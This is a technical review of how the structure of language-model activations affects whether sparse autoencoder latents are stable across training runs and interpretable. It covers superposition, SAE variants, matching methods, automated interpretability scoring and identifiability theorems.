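# How the structure of activations affects the stability and interpretability of sparse autoencoder latents

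## What a sparse autoencoder assumes about the activations it is trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break them into parts a person can name. It takes a vector of those activations and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long list it has learned. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions Arabic text and citations in scientific papers as two concepts that early SAEs found in a one-layer language model.

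Neuroscientists used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. It became popular in language-model interpretability in 2023, and by 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Results since then have been mixed. Peng and colleagues report that simple baselines outperform SAEs at detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance, and they argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. In that use, the list of learned directions is itself the finding, so it matters whether a second training run would produce the same list. Often it would not. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations had only about 30% of their learned directions in common. How far two runs agree depends partly on the training method and partly on whether the activations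 contain a set of distinct directions to find.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. The numbers in that vector are the token's activations at that layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test subject, has 768 activations per token at each layer. They are hard to interpret one at a time because many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

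The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set the idea out for features that correspond to directions. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and value $f_i$, the activation vector is

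$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d .$$

A space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. A network that uses almost perpendicular directions can therefore store far more features than it has neurons. These features interfere with each other, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it.

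Whether a network benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions depends on sparsity, that is, on how rarely each feature is active. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

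Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$. Reading the first feature as the positive part of $h$ and the second as the positive part of $-h$ is exactly right unless both are active, in which case they cancel. This nonlinear reading recovers $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% when $p$ is 0.05. No linear reading recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. Nonlinear readings can also fail. If three features lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane and are all equally active, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no active features.

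These calculations all concern features that someone specified in advance. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much would generalise to real networks, and no one has a true list of a trained language model's features to check against. The SAE also assumes that activations are sums of feature directions, which is itself a hypothesis (the linear representation hypothesis).

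### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to run the sum backwards. Given only the activations, it has to find both the directions and the values. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of high variance, cannot do this under superposition, because it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. An SAE has one hidden layer, usually many times wider than its input, and works in two steps:

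$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The result is the sparse code $z$, and each of its entries is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. The decoder sums the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one per latent, each weighted by that latent's entry in $z$. These columns are the latents' directions, and together they form the dictionary. This report uses "latent" rather than "feature" for the hidden units because it is in question whether a latent corresponds to any feature of the network.

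Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss of the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z) .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are too active, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Researchers often report reconstruction quality as explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that $\hat{x}$ captures.

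The oldest variant in this line of work uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and takes $S$ to be the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the latent activations. L1 is convenient to optimise, but it penalises the size of the activations as well as the number of active latents. Suppose a single latent with a unit-length direction should have the value $t$. Minimising $(t-a)^2 + \lambda a$ gives $a = t - \lambda/2$, so the SAE understates the latent whenever it is active. Shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to match would also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so SAE training typically holds the decoder columns at unit length.

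TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets the number of active latents directly and the main loss is just reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4 at OpenAI. Using a fixed $k$ amounts to assuming that every token contains the same number of features. A later variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active latents per token over a batch. Wide SAEs also tend to fill up with dead latents, which stop activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. An auxiliary loss term and a particular choice of starting weights reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

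*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. This fixes a problem with ReLU, which lets false positives through because the encoder's raw value for an absent feature is low but not always negative. With ReLU, lowering the bias to stop them also lowers the values of features that are present. The penalty is the L0 norm, which counts active latents. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and training uses a smoothed estimate instead.

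These variants differ in how they enforce sparsity, but their losses all reward only sparse reconstruction. None has a term for whether a latent is interpretable, how later layers use the activations, or whether another training run would learn the same latents.

Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE with only one latent active at a time can have a latent in every direction, so it can reconstruct any activation perfectly with the sparsest possible code. Yet its dictionary is "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and it would do just as well on noise as on language. With the starting weights that Gao and colleagues use, a TopK SAE of infinite width is optimal before training begins.

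A real SAE has a limited number of latents, so it reduces its error fastest by placing them where activations recur. Even then, the code with the lowest loss may not match the true features. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and often occur together, producing the activation (1, 1). With one latent per feature, the code has two active latents and an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along (0.707, 0.707) reproduces the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. An SAE with a spare latent can therefore lower its loss by learning the combination. Shi and colleagues attribute a documented failure called absorption to this kind of reduction in loss. In absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one in some contexts, so the general latent does not fire where one would expect it to.

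### From structured to unstructured activations

An SAE produces a dictionary and a reconstruction for any activations, even ones that violate its assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each SAE architecture carries implicit assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the data, and that both good reconstruction and latents that each cleanly represent one concept depend on how well those assumptions hold.

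Activations are structured to the extent that they have regularities beyond their mean and covariance, especially when they are sparse sums of recurring, distinct directions. Structure can differ in kind as well as degree. In the best case, the activations match the SAE's assumptions. Each is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, and those directions point well apart and recur often enough for training to find them.

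Some structure in activations comes from the text and would be there even if the network had learned nothing. Tokens recur, and a network that assigns each token a fixed vector will produce recurring activations even when its weights are random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows how sparse structure in the input can survive random weights. If an input is a sparse sum $x = Dz$ plus a little noise, multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$ plus noise, which is again a sparse sum, with the same code $z$ but new directions. An SAE that recovered those directions would have found real structure, but that structure would come from the text. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity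 or increasing it matters more in random transformers.

Many directions can also lie in the same small subspace. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) build a synthetic example with 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the directions lie in a single plane. The activations are still sparse sums of fixed directions, but a sum of directions in the plane is also a point in that plane, and many other sets of directions could produce the same points. The data can therefore be enough to locate the plane but not to determine which 20 directions produced it.

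The assumption that each concept is a single direction fails when a concept occupies a curved set of activations. Shi and colleagues review work in which language models represent days of the week and months of the year around circles in two-dimensional subspaces. They add that compressing correlated one-dimensional features into a layer could also produce a circle, so the interpretation of these circles is open to dispute. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a dictionary can cover a curved set. A small group of latents can span a space that contains the whole curve, or a series of latents can serve as landmarks along it. A smooth circle has no preferred positions for landmarks, so two training runs could plausibly place them differently.

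Isotropic Gaussian noise, whose vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, is the unstructured extreme. If an SAE is trained on such noise, rotating its encoder and decoder together leaves its average loss unchanged, because rotated noise has the same distribution as the original. Infinitely many dictionaries are therefore equally optimal, and which one a training run finds depends on chance. Heap and colleagues use a similar kind of noise as a control, drawing a new Gaussian vector each time a token occurs so that no token has a consistent representation. Real activations may also contain some unstructured noise. Gao and colleagues found that their formulas for reconstruction error fit much better when they included a minimum error that widening the SAE does not remove, and they suggest unstructured noise as one possible reason.

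### Measuring whether latents come back

Stability is the degree to which SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds learn the same latents. The seed determines the random choices in a training run. In their experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues use the same order of activations in every run, so the seed changes only the SAE's initial weights.

Runs are usually compared by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The latents must first be paired across runs, because latent 500 in one run has no special relation to latent 500 in another. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in run A with a different latent in run B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in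 B, so several latents in A can share a partner. Under both rules, a pair counts as a match only if its similarity reaches a threshold, which Gerasimov and colleagues set at 0.7.

The two rules can disagree. Let run A learn the two feature directions from the earlier example and their combination, and let run B learn three other directions. The cosine similarities are:

| | B1 (0.98, 0.2) | B2 (−0.707, −0.707) | B3 (0.6, 0.8) |
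|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0) | 0.98 | −0.71 | 0.60 |
| A2 (0, 1) | 0.20 | −0.71 | 0.80 |
| A3 (0.707, 0.707) | 0.83 | −1.00 | 0.99 |

Under many-to-one matching, all three of A's latents have a partner: A1 matches B1, while A2 and A3 both match B3. Under one-to-one matching, A2 and A3 cannot share B3. The best overall assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2 at −0.71, far below the threshold. The measured agreement between the same two dictionaries is therefore three out of three latents with many-to-one matching and two out of three with one-to-one matching. The result also depends on which run one starts from. Going from B to A, only B1 and B3 have partners, even under many-to-one matching. B2 points exactly opposite to A3, and because latent activations are non-negative, B2 cannot replace A3 by taking a negative value.

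Two dimensions exaggerate the problem because directions have so little room to differ. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, and even the best match among 16,384 random directions would reach only about 0.15, so a similarity of 0.7 is not due to chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their many-to-one rule with Hungarian matching, the set of matched latents hardly changed (the intersection over union of the two sets was 0.978). The threshold is more questionable than the matching rule, because directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart and only about half of one's squared length lies along the other. Raising the threshold lowers the measured stability of every SAE type they tested, though it doesn't change the ranking of the types, so a percentage of shared latents means little unless the threshold is also given.

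Comparing two runs yields only a yes or a no for each latent. To grade latents more finely, Gerasimov and colleagues train many SAEs, take one as the anchor and count, for each anchor latent $i$, the number $X_i$ of the other $N$ runs that contain a match. The share

$$\hat{p}_i = X_i / N$$

estimates the latent's reappearance probability. They label a latent stable if this is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparison runs, as in their main experiment, a stable latent has to turn up in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in no more than four.

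### Scoring whether latents have a description

None of these measures involves looking at what a latent responds to. Dictionaries can contain millions of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use language models instead. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used pipeline for this. The pipeline runs the SAE over 10 million tokens and records where each latent is active. An explainer model then receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent fires, with the active tokens emphasised and their strengths listed, and writes a short explanation. A second model, the scorer, uses that explanation to predict where the latent is active in new snippets.

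In detection, the scorer judges whether the latent fires anywhere in each snippet. In fuzzing, particular tokens in the snippets are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. An explanation that identifies the right token but misses the context it needs can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. Studies often summarize the answers with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In an older method, simulation, a model predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Simulation takes far more compute, and fuzzing scores agree with it most closely among the methods that take less.

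An explanation's score depends heavily on the examples used to test it. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every use of "stop" still earned a high simulation score. This kind of error is easy to miss when the negative examples are random snippets, because few of them contain the word. Random negatives are common, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a set-up with 50 activating and 50 random snippets per latent. The full title of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) states that pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores. A latent can also score low even when its effect on the output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6.

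Stability and interpretability are separate questions because their measurements use largely different information. A stability figure compares decoder directions across runs and uses no explanations. An automatic interpretability score uses the activations of one latent in one run, so it would be the same even if every other run disagreed. For example, if the two features in run A's third latent were "French" and "legal language", the latent would respond most strongly to French legal documents, and a language model could describe it in three words and predict its activations well. Another run that allocated its latents differently might still contain nothing like it. Conversely, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than a tenth of all tokens tend to be hard to interpret, but such a latent could still appear in every run and count as stable.

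## When theory says the latents are determined by the data

### Noise with no preferred directions

On isotropic Gaussian noise, an SAE's average loss stays the same if its encoder and decoder rotate together, so different seeds have no reason to learn the same latents. The algebra is short. For any rotation $Q$ of the activation space, replace the encoder matrix with $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$, the decoder matrix with $QW_{\text{dec}}$ and the decoder bias with $Qb_{\text{dec}}$. If the new SAE receives the rotated input $Qx$, it computes

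$$\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top Qx + b_{\text{enc}}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) = z ,$$

which is the code that the old SAE assigned to $x$. Its reconstruction is $Q\hat{x}$, and since rotations preserve length, $\lVert Qx - Q\hat{x}\rVert = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert$. The new SAE therefore has the same error and the same sparsity penalty on $Qx$ as the old one had on $x$. Since isotropic noise is as likely to produce $Qx$ as $x$, the two average losses are equal.

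A similar result is well known from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals such as several voices recorded by several microphones. It assumes the recordings are linear mixtures of independent sources. Whitening the recordings, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variance, uses up all the information in the covariance and leaves only a rotation unknown. If the sources are non-Gaussian, the method can find this rotation because the distribution of the whitened data differs between directions. Independent Gaussian sources of equal variance have the same distribution in every direction, so the method can separate a mixture only if at most one source is Gaussian. This is why structured activations are defined by their regularities beyond the mean and covariance.

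Reconstruction error alone does not determine a dictionary, even on structured data. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, recall that a linear autoencoder with fewer latents than dimensions finds the subspace of highest variance but not particular directions within it. If the decoder mixes the latents in any invertible way, the encoder can undo the mixing and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Sparsity can remove this freedom, because mixing the latents usually turns a sparse code into a dense one.

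How far two unrelated dictionaries agree by chance depends on the numbers of latents and dimensions. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best match among $F$ random directions therefore has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}} .$$

The SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues train on GPT-2 have 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions. For these, the formula gives 0.16, slightly above the exact average of just under 0.15. Quadrupling the number of latents would raise the formula's value only to 0.17. A chance match at the usual threshold of 0.7 would take more than $10^{100}$ random directions. Chance agreement is higher among latents that share a small subspace, because $d$ is then the dimension of that subspace.

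When latents from different runs match more closely than chance can explain, uneven variance in the activations could be the cause, so the match doesn't prove that the activations are sparse sums of distinct directions. Yet high variance along a direction does not guarantee a stable latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines five models whose activations vary far more along some directions than others. On average, only 5–11% of the 50 most important latents were shared between seeds, against 47–63% for whole dictionaries. Different seeds covered the first principal component, the direction of highest variance, with different sets of latents. A TopK SAE limits only which latents fire, so several ways of dividing that component among latents gave the same reconstruction loss.

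### One dictionary, several codes

Two runs could even learn the same dictionary but encode the same activation differently. For example, if the dictionary consists of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), the activation (1, 0.4) is 1 times the first direction plus 0.4 times the second, but also 0.6 times the first plus 0.566 times the third. Both codes have two active latents and no reconstruction error, so a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has the same loss either way. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose values add up to 1.17 instead of 1.4, even if the activation really came from the first two features.

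Subtracting the codes gives (0.4, 0.4, −0.566), which the decoder maps to zero. In general, if two different codes with at most $m$ active latents produce the same activation, their difference has at most $2m$ nonzero entries and decodes to zero. This can't happen if every set of $2m$ directions in the dictionary is linearly independent. Wang and colleagues state this condition in terms of the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions. Codes are unique if the spark is greater than $2m$. Three directions in a plane are always dependent, so the spark in the example is 3, which guarantees unique codes only when a single latent is active.

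Computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers use conditions that are stricter but easier to check. One is that codes with $m$ active latents are unique if $\mu(2m-1) < 1$, where the mutual coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. Wang and colleagues write the condition as $\mu(m-1) < 1$, which is too weak to guarantee uniqueness. The three directions above satisfy this weaker condition, with $\mu = 0.707$ and $m = 2$, but (1, 0.4) still has two codes.

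SAEs of the usual size cannot meet the coherence condition. Any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions includes a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, according to the Welch bound, a standard lower limit on coherence. The condition can therefore cover at most 14 active latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues use 64. Their codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

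The restricted isometry property (RIP) considers groups of directions instead of pairs. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, describe it as a stronger formal condition from the theory of sparse recovery, where the dictionary is known and only the code is missing. With $D$ for the decoder matrix, RIP requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

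for every vector $z$ with up to a given number of nonzero entries. In other words, decoding roughly preserves length. If this holds for $2m$ nonzero entries with $\delta$ below 1, the difference between two codes with $m$ active latents can't decode to zero, so the codes are unique. A small $\delta$ also keeps small errors in the activation from causing large changes in the code. Checking the condition directly is hopeless, though. With 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, there are about $10^{96}$ possible sets of active latents.

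### When the dictionary is unknown

To learn its dictionary as well as its codes, an SAE needs data in which the features occur in varied combinations. If two features always occur together, the data can determine the plane spanned by their directions but not the directions themselves. If a third feature sometimes replaces the second, some data points lie in another plane, and the two planes intersect along the direction of the first feature.

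Wang and colleagues overlook this requirement in their recovery theorem. They assume a spark above $2m$ and sparse codes, and conclude that the best dictionary under their training objective is the true one. This doesn't follow without a condition on which combinations of features occur. The simplest counterexample is a feature that never occurs in the data, since no method could recover its direction.

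Classical work on dictionary learning gives conditions under which the dictionary and the codes can be recovered from data. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a 2012 paper by Spielman, Wang and Wright as evidence that dictionary learning can recover both consistently. Spielman and colleagues studied randomly generated sparse codes and square dictionaries, which have as many directions as dimensions. SAEs usually have many times more latents than dimensions. For dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, Choi and colleagues point to a 2016 result by Agarwal and colleagues on algorithms that alternate between estimating the codes and updating the dictionary. Such an algorithm can recover both if it has enough observations and starts from a dictionary close to the true one.

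*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) has a comparable result for autoencoders with a ReLU encoder and a squared loss. If the code is wide enough, the expected gradient of the loss is very small throughout a neighbourhood of the true dictionary, so a training run that reached this neighbourhood would change its weights only slowly. But a small gradient does not imply that the true dictionary is a minimum, and the result does not show that a run with random starting weights would reach this neighbourhood. Because seeds differ in their starting weights, results about the neighbourhood of the true dictionary can't establish that runs with different seeds will learn the same latents.

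*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies the spark condition to TopK SAEs. As Wang and colleagues summarise the argument, if an SAE has exactly $k$ active latents and no reconstruction error, decoding a code and encoding the result must return the same code. Two codes therefore can't decode to the same activation, so the spark must exceed $2k$. The argument works if this holds for every possible code with $k$ active latents, but zero error on the data guarantees it only for the codes that the encoder produces. In the planar example, an encoder could represent every point with positive coordinates using the first two directions and never make an error, and the spark would still be 3.

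### The theorems of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello

Nelson and colleagues avoid this gap by placing their conditions on the codes that SAEs produce from the data. They define identifiability by comparing two SAEs with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and decoder matrices $D$ and $D'$, trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if some matrix $\Pi$ that reorders the latents, and may flip their signs, gives

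$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^\top\rVert \le \epsilon_D ,$$

where the inequality for the codes holds for almost every activation $x$. If activations are bounded, any two SAEs satisfy this for large enough tolerances, so the definition means little until one knows how small $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ are. It also makes no reference to true features, because Nelson and colleagues wanted a definition that researchers can test on real models. Agreement between runs is nonetheless a precondition for recovering true features, since two runs that disagree can't both be right.

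Their impossibility result, Theorem 3.2, shows that a shared dictionary does not guarantee shared codes. The proof constructs a dictionary in which all directions lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace, and two different pairs of directions span the same plane. For $k = 2$, the pairs could be (1, 0) with (0, 1), and (0.894, 0.447) with (0.447, 0.894). The activation (1, 0.8) then has coefficients 1 and 0.8 on the first pair, or 0.894 and 0.447 on the second. The same switch is possible for every reconstruction, so for any continuous encoder with at most $k$ active latents, there is another with the same reconstruction error on every input. The two encoders activate different latents on some input as long as some reconstruction has a component in the plane.

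Some of these switches need negative values, which ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs do not allow. The activation (1, 0.4), for example, would need −0.15 times the last direction. More importantly, the theorem concerns a dictionary built for the purpose, and it does not show that trained SAEs learn dictionaries like this one. Nelson and colleagues write in their abstract that they show theoretically that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. The theorem establishes only that different codes are possible, so any claim about what is likely has to rest on experiments.

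Nelson and colleagues' positive result needs a condition that excludes such dictionaries. They call it the approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP). It requires the RIP inequality to hold for every union of two supports that occur in the data, where the support of a code is its set of active latents. In the first example, the two codes for (1, 0.4) have the supports {1, 2} and {1, 3}, whose union contains all three directions in the plane. The matrix of dot products between these directions has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2. The example therefore fails aRIP, which requires all the eigenvalues to lie between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$ for some $\delta$ below 1.

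Two further assumptions concern how varied the codes are. Sufficient richness requires that for every latent $i$, some two inputs share only latent $i$, and that for any two latents, some two inputs have disjoint supports, each containing one of the latents. Sufficient diversity requires that on each support, the values of the active latents are spread over a region with positive volume in $k$ dimensions.

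The richness assumption could plausibly fail for a language model in two ways. If one latent fired on every input, any two inputs would share it, so no other latent could be the only one they had in common. A strict hierarchy would also break the assumption. If a latent for golden retrievers never fired without a latent for dogs, any two inputs that shared the first would also share the second. Rare exceptions are formally enough to satisfy the assumption, which only requires the right combinations to have positive probability, but a few exceptions may have little effect on the dictionary in a finite training run.

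Theorem 3.6 then considers two SAEs that both meet these conditions and whose reconstruction errors never have a length above $\epsilon$. After matching, the directions $d_i$ and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ of paired latents satisfy, with a sign $s_i$ of 1 or −1,

$$\lVert d_i - s_i d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert \le 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2} .$$

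The constant $\zeta$ measures how diverse the codes are. For each support, the data must contain $k$ inputs whose codes form a $k \times k$ matrix with no singular value below $\zeta$, so $\zeta$ is small if the active values barely vary in some direction. A similar bound holds for the codes. Both bounds shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does if everything else stays fixed.

The proof generalises the example of the two planes. The latents in each support span a $k$-dimensional subspace, and aRIP keeps the subspaces of different supports apart. Because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations with little error, and the activations on each support vary in all $k$ dimensions, every subspace in one run must lie close to a subspace in the other. Richness guarantees that two of the supports share only latent $i$. Nelson and colleagues show that the corresponding supports in the other run also share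 exactly one latent, which must be the partner of $i$. Once every latent has a partner, aRIP and the low error imply that the codes agree.

The table gives the full list of assumptions in the proof, including two technical ones.

| Condition | What must hold | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| aRIP | Directions in any two observed supports are jointly independent by a margin | Dictionary, on the supports that the encoder selects |
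| Richness | Every latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share | Data, as encoded |
| Diversity | Active values on each support vary in all $k$ dimensions | Data, as encoded |
| Boundedness | Activations have a maximum length | Data |
| Low error | Reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit | Encoder and dictionary together |
| Least-squares values | Given the support, the active values minimise the error | Encoder |

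Richness and diversity depend on how a trained encoder represents the data, so examining activations before training can't show that SAEs trained on them will be stable. The activations matter indirectly, because an SAE can meet all the conditions at once if the activations are sparse sums of distinct directions in varied combinations.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Nelson and colleagues corrected the theorem after the paper was accepted. They were translating the proofs into Lean, so that a computer could check them, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that the original diversity assumption was too weak. It required a varied set of codes on each support of one SAE, but the proof works only if those codes also share a support in the other SAE. The new assumption about positive volume ensures this. The Lean proof covers the matching of latents and the final bounds, but not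 the step from the new diversity assumption to the varied set of codes. It also shows that the bounds require neither the least-squares condition nor the part of richness about disjoint supports.

The new assumption is still an idealisation for language models, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length can produce only finitely many activation vectors, and a finite set of points has no volume. Nelson and colleagues consider it pathological for the activations on a support to vary in fewer than $k$ dimensions. That judgement seems hasty for early layers. Activations taken straight from the token embeddings have one fixed value per token, so a support that fires for a single token contains a single point.

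The limit on the error is a more serious obstacle. The proof requires

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)} .$$

Suppose that activations have length 1 and 40 latents are active. In the most favourable case, the active directions are exactly perpendicular, so $\delta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, and $\zeta$ is about 1, the largest value it could then have. The theorem then allows an error of length at most 0.0066, or about 0.00004 when squared. Nelson and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.166 for a TopK SAE on activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. That is almost 4,000 times the squared limit, and the theorem requires the error to stay below the limit on practically every input, not just on average. The proof also guarantees only a value of $\zeta$ far below 1, because the formula for $\zeta$ divides by the number of possible supports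 and then takes a $k$-th power.

Theorem 3.6 therefore gives no usable bound for current SAEs on real activations. It is useful because it shows which properties make two runs converge as their error goes to zero. Runs with larger errors may still agree, and Nelson and colleagues find partial agreement on real activations.

An SAE can't come near the required error on isotropic noise. The subspace spanned by a fixed set of 40 latents captures on average 40/768 of the noise's variance, or about 5%. Even if an SAE with 4,096 latents always chose the best of its $10^{96}$ possible sets of 40, a counting argument limits it to about 56% of the variance. Isotropic noise doesn't lie near a limited collection of low-dimensional subspaces, as activations must for an SAE to drive its error towards zero with a few active latents.

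It is also uncertain whether trained dictionaries satisfy aRIP. Nelson and colleagues estimate it by averaging the squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 over sets of 80 directions. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, and the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scores 0.18. The theorem, however, depends on the eigenvalue furthest from 1. An eigenvalue of 0 would make some codes exactly ambiguous but add only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the average. The score can therefore be low even when the condition fails completely, so a low score doesn't justify the abstract's claim that learned dictionaries satisfy an approximate form of RIP.

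### Correct directions with incorrect values

An SAE with the correct dictionary still needs an encoder that can find the right code. Its latent values may be wrong even if it also reconstructs its inputs exactly. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, studies this ideal case and derives upper and lower bounds on the error in those values. The upper bound depends on the coherence of the dictionary and the sparsity of the codes. The lower bound comes from unstable encoder–decoder dynamics, which roughly means that decoding a code and encoding the result may not return the original code.

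Coherence can make a simple encoder select the wrong latents. Suppose the dictionary consists of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, of which 40 are active with a value of 1, and the encoder reads each latent by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation. The other active directions overlap slightly with the one being read, so readings of active latents are typically off by about 0.23. Among the thousands of inactive latents, the highest false reading will be around 0.8. The lowest reading of an active latent will be around 0.5, so keeping the 40 highest readings would include some inactive latents. A trained encoder can do better, but it still has only one linear layer and a threshold or ranking to remove the interference.

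Choi and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation on synthetic data with 3,072 true directions and about 60 active features per input. A ReLU SAE learned directions with an average cosine of 0.983 to the true ones, but the correlation between its latent values and the true values was only 0.833. When they kept the decoder fixed and optimised the latent values separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the error came from the encoder. This optimisation helped little when the learned directions were poor. With 12,288 true directions, the SAE's average cosine was 0.367, and the correlation rose only from 0.157 to 0.168.

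Other failures come from the training objective and would persist with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) analyses a model in which features are directions with positive values. It finds that sparse reconstruction can by itself reward merging several features into one latent or splitting one feature across several. It also finds that recovering a feature's direction does not in general imply recovering which inputs it is active on, or vice versa. The two coincide under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al.) uses a closed-form solution to show that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse.

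An SAE can therefore be identifiable without recovering the true features. If only one dictionary achieves the lowest loss and it merges two features, a perfect optimiser will find the merged latent with every seed. So Nelson and colleagues do not claim that SAEs with good aRIP scores recover the true features, or that two SAEs that agree on the training distribution will agree on other data.

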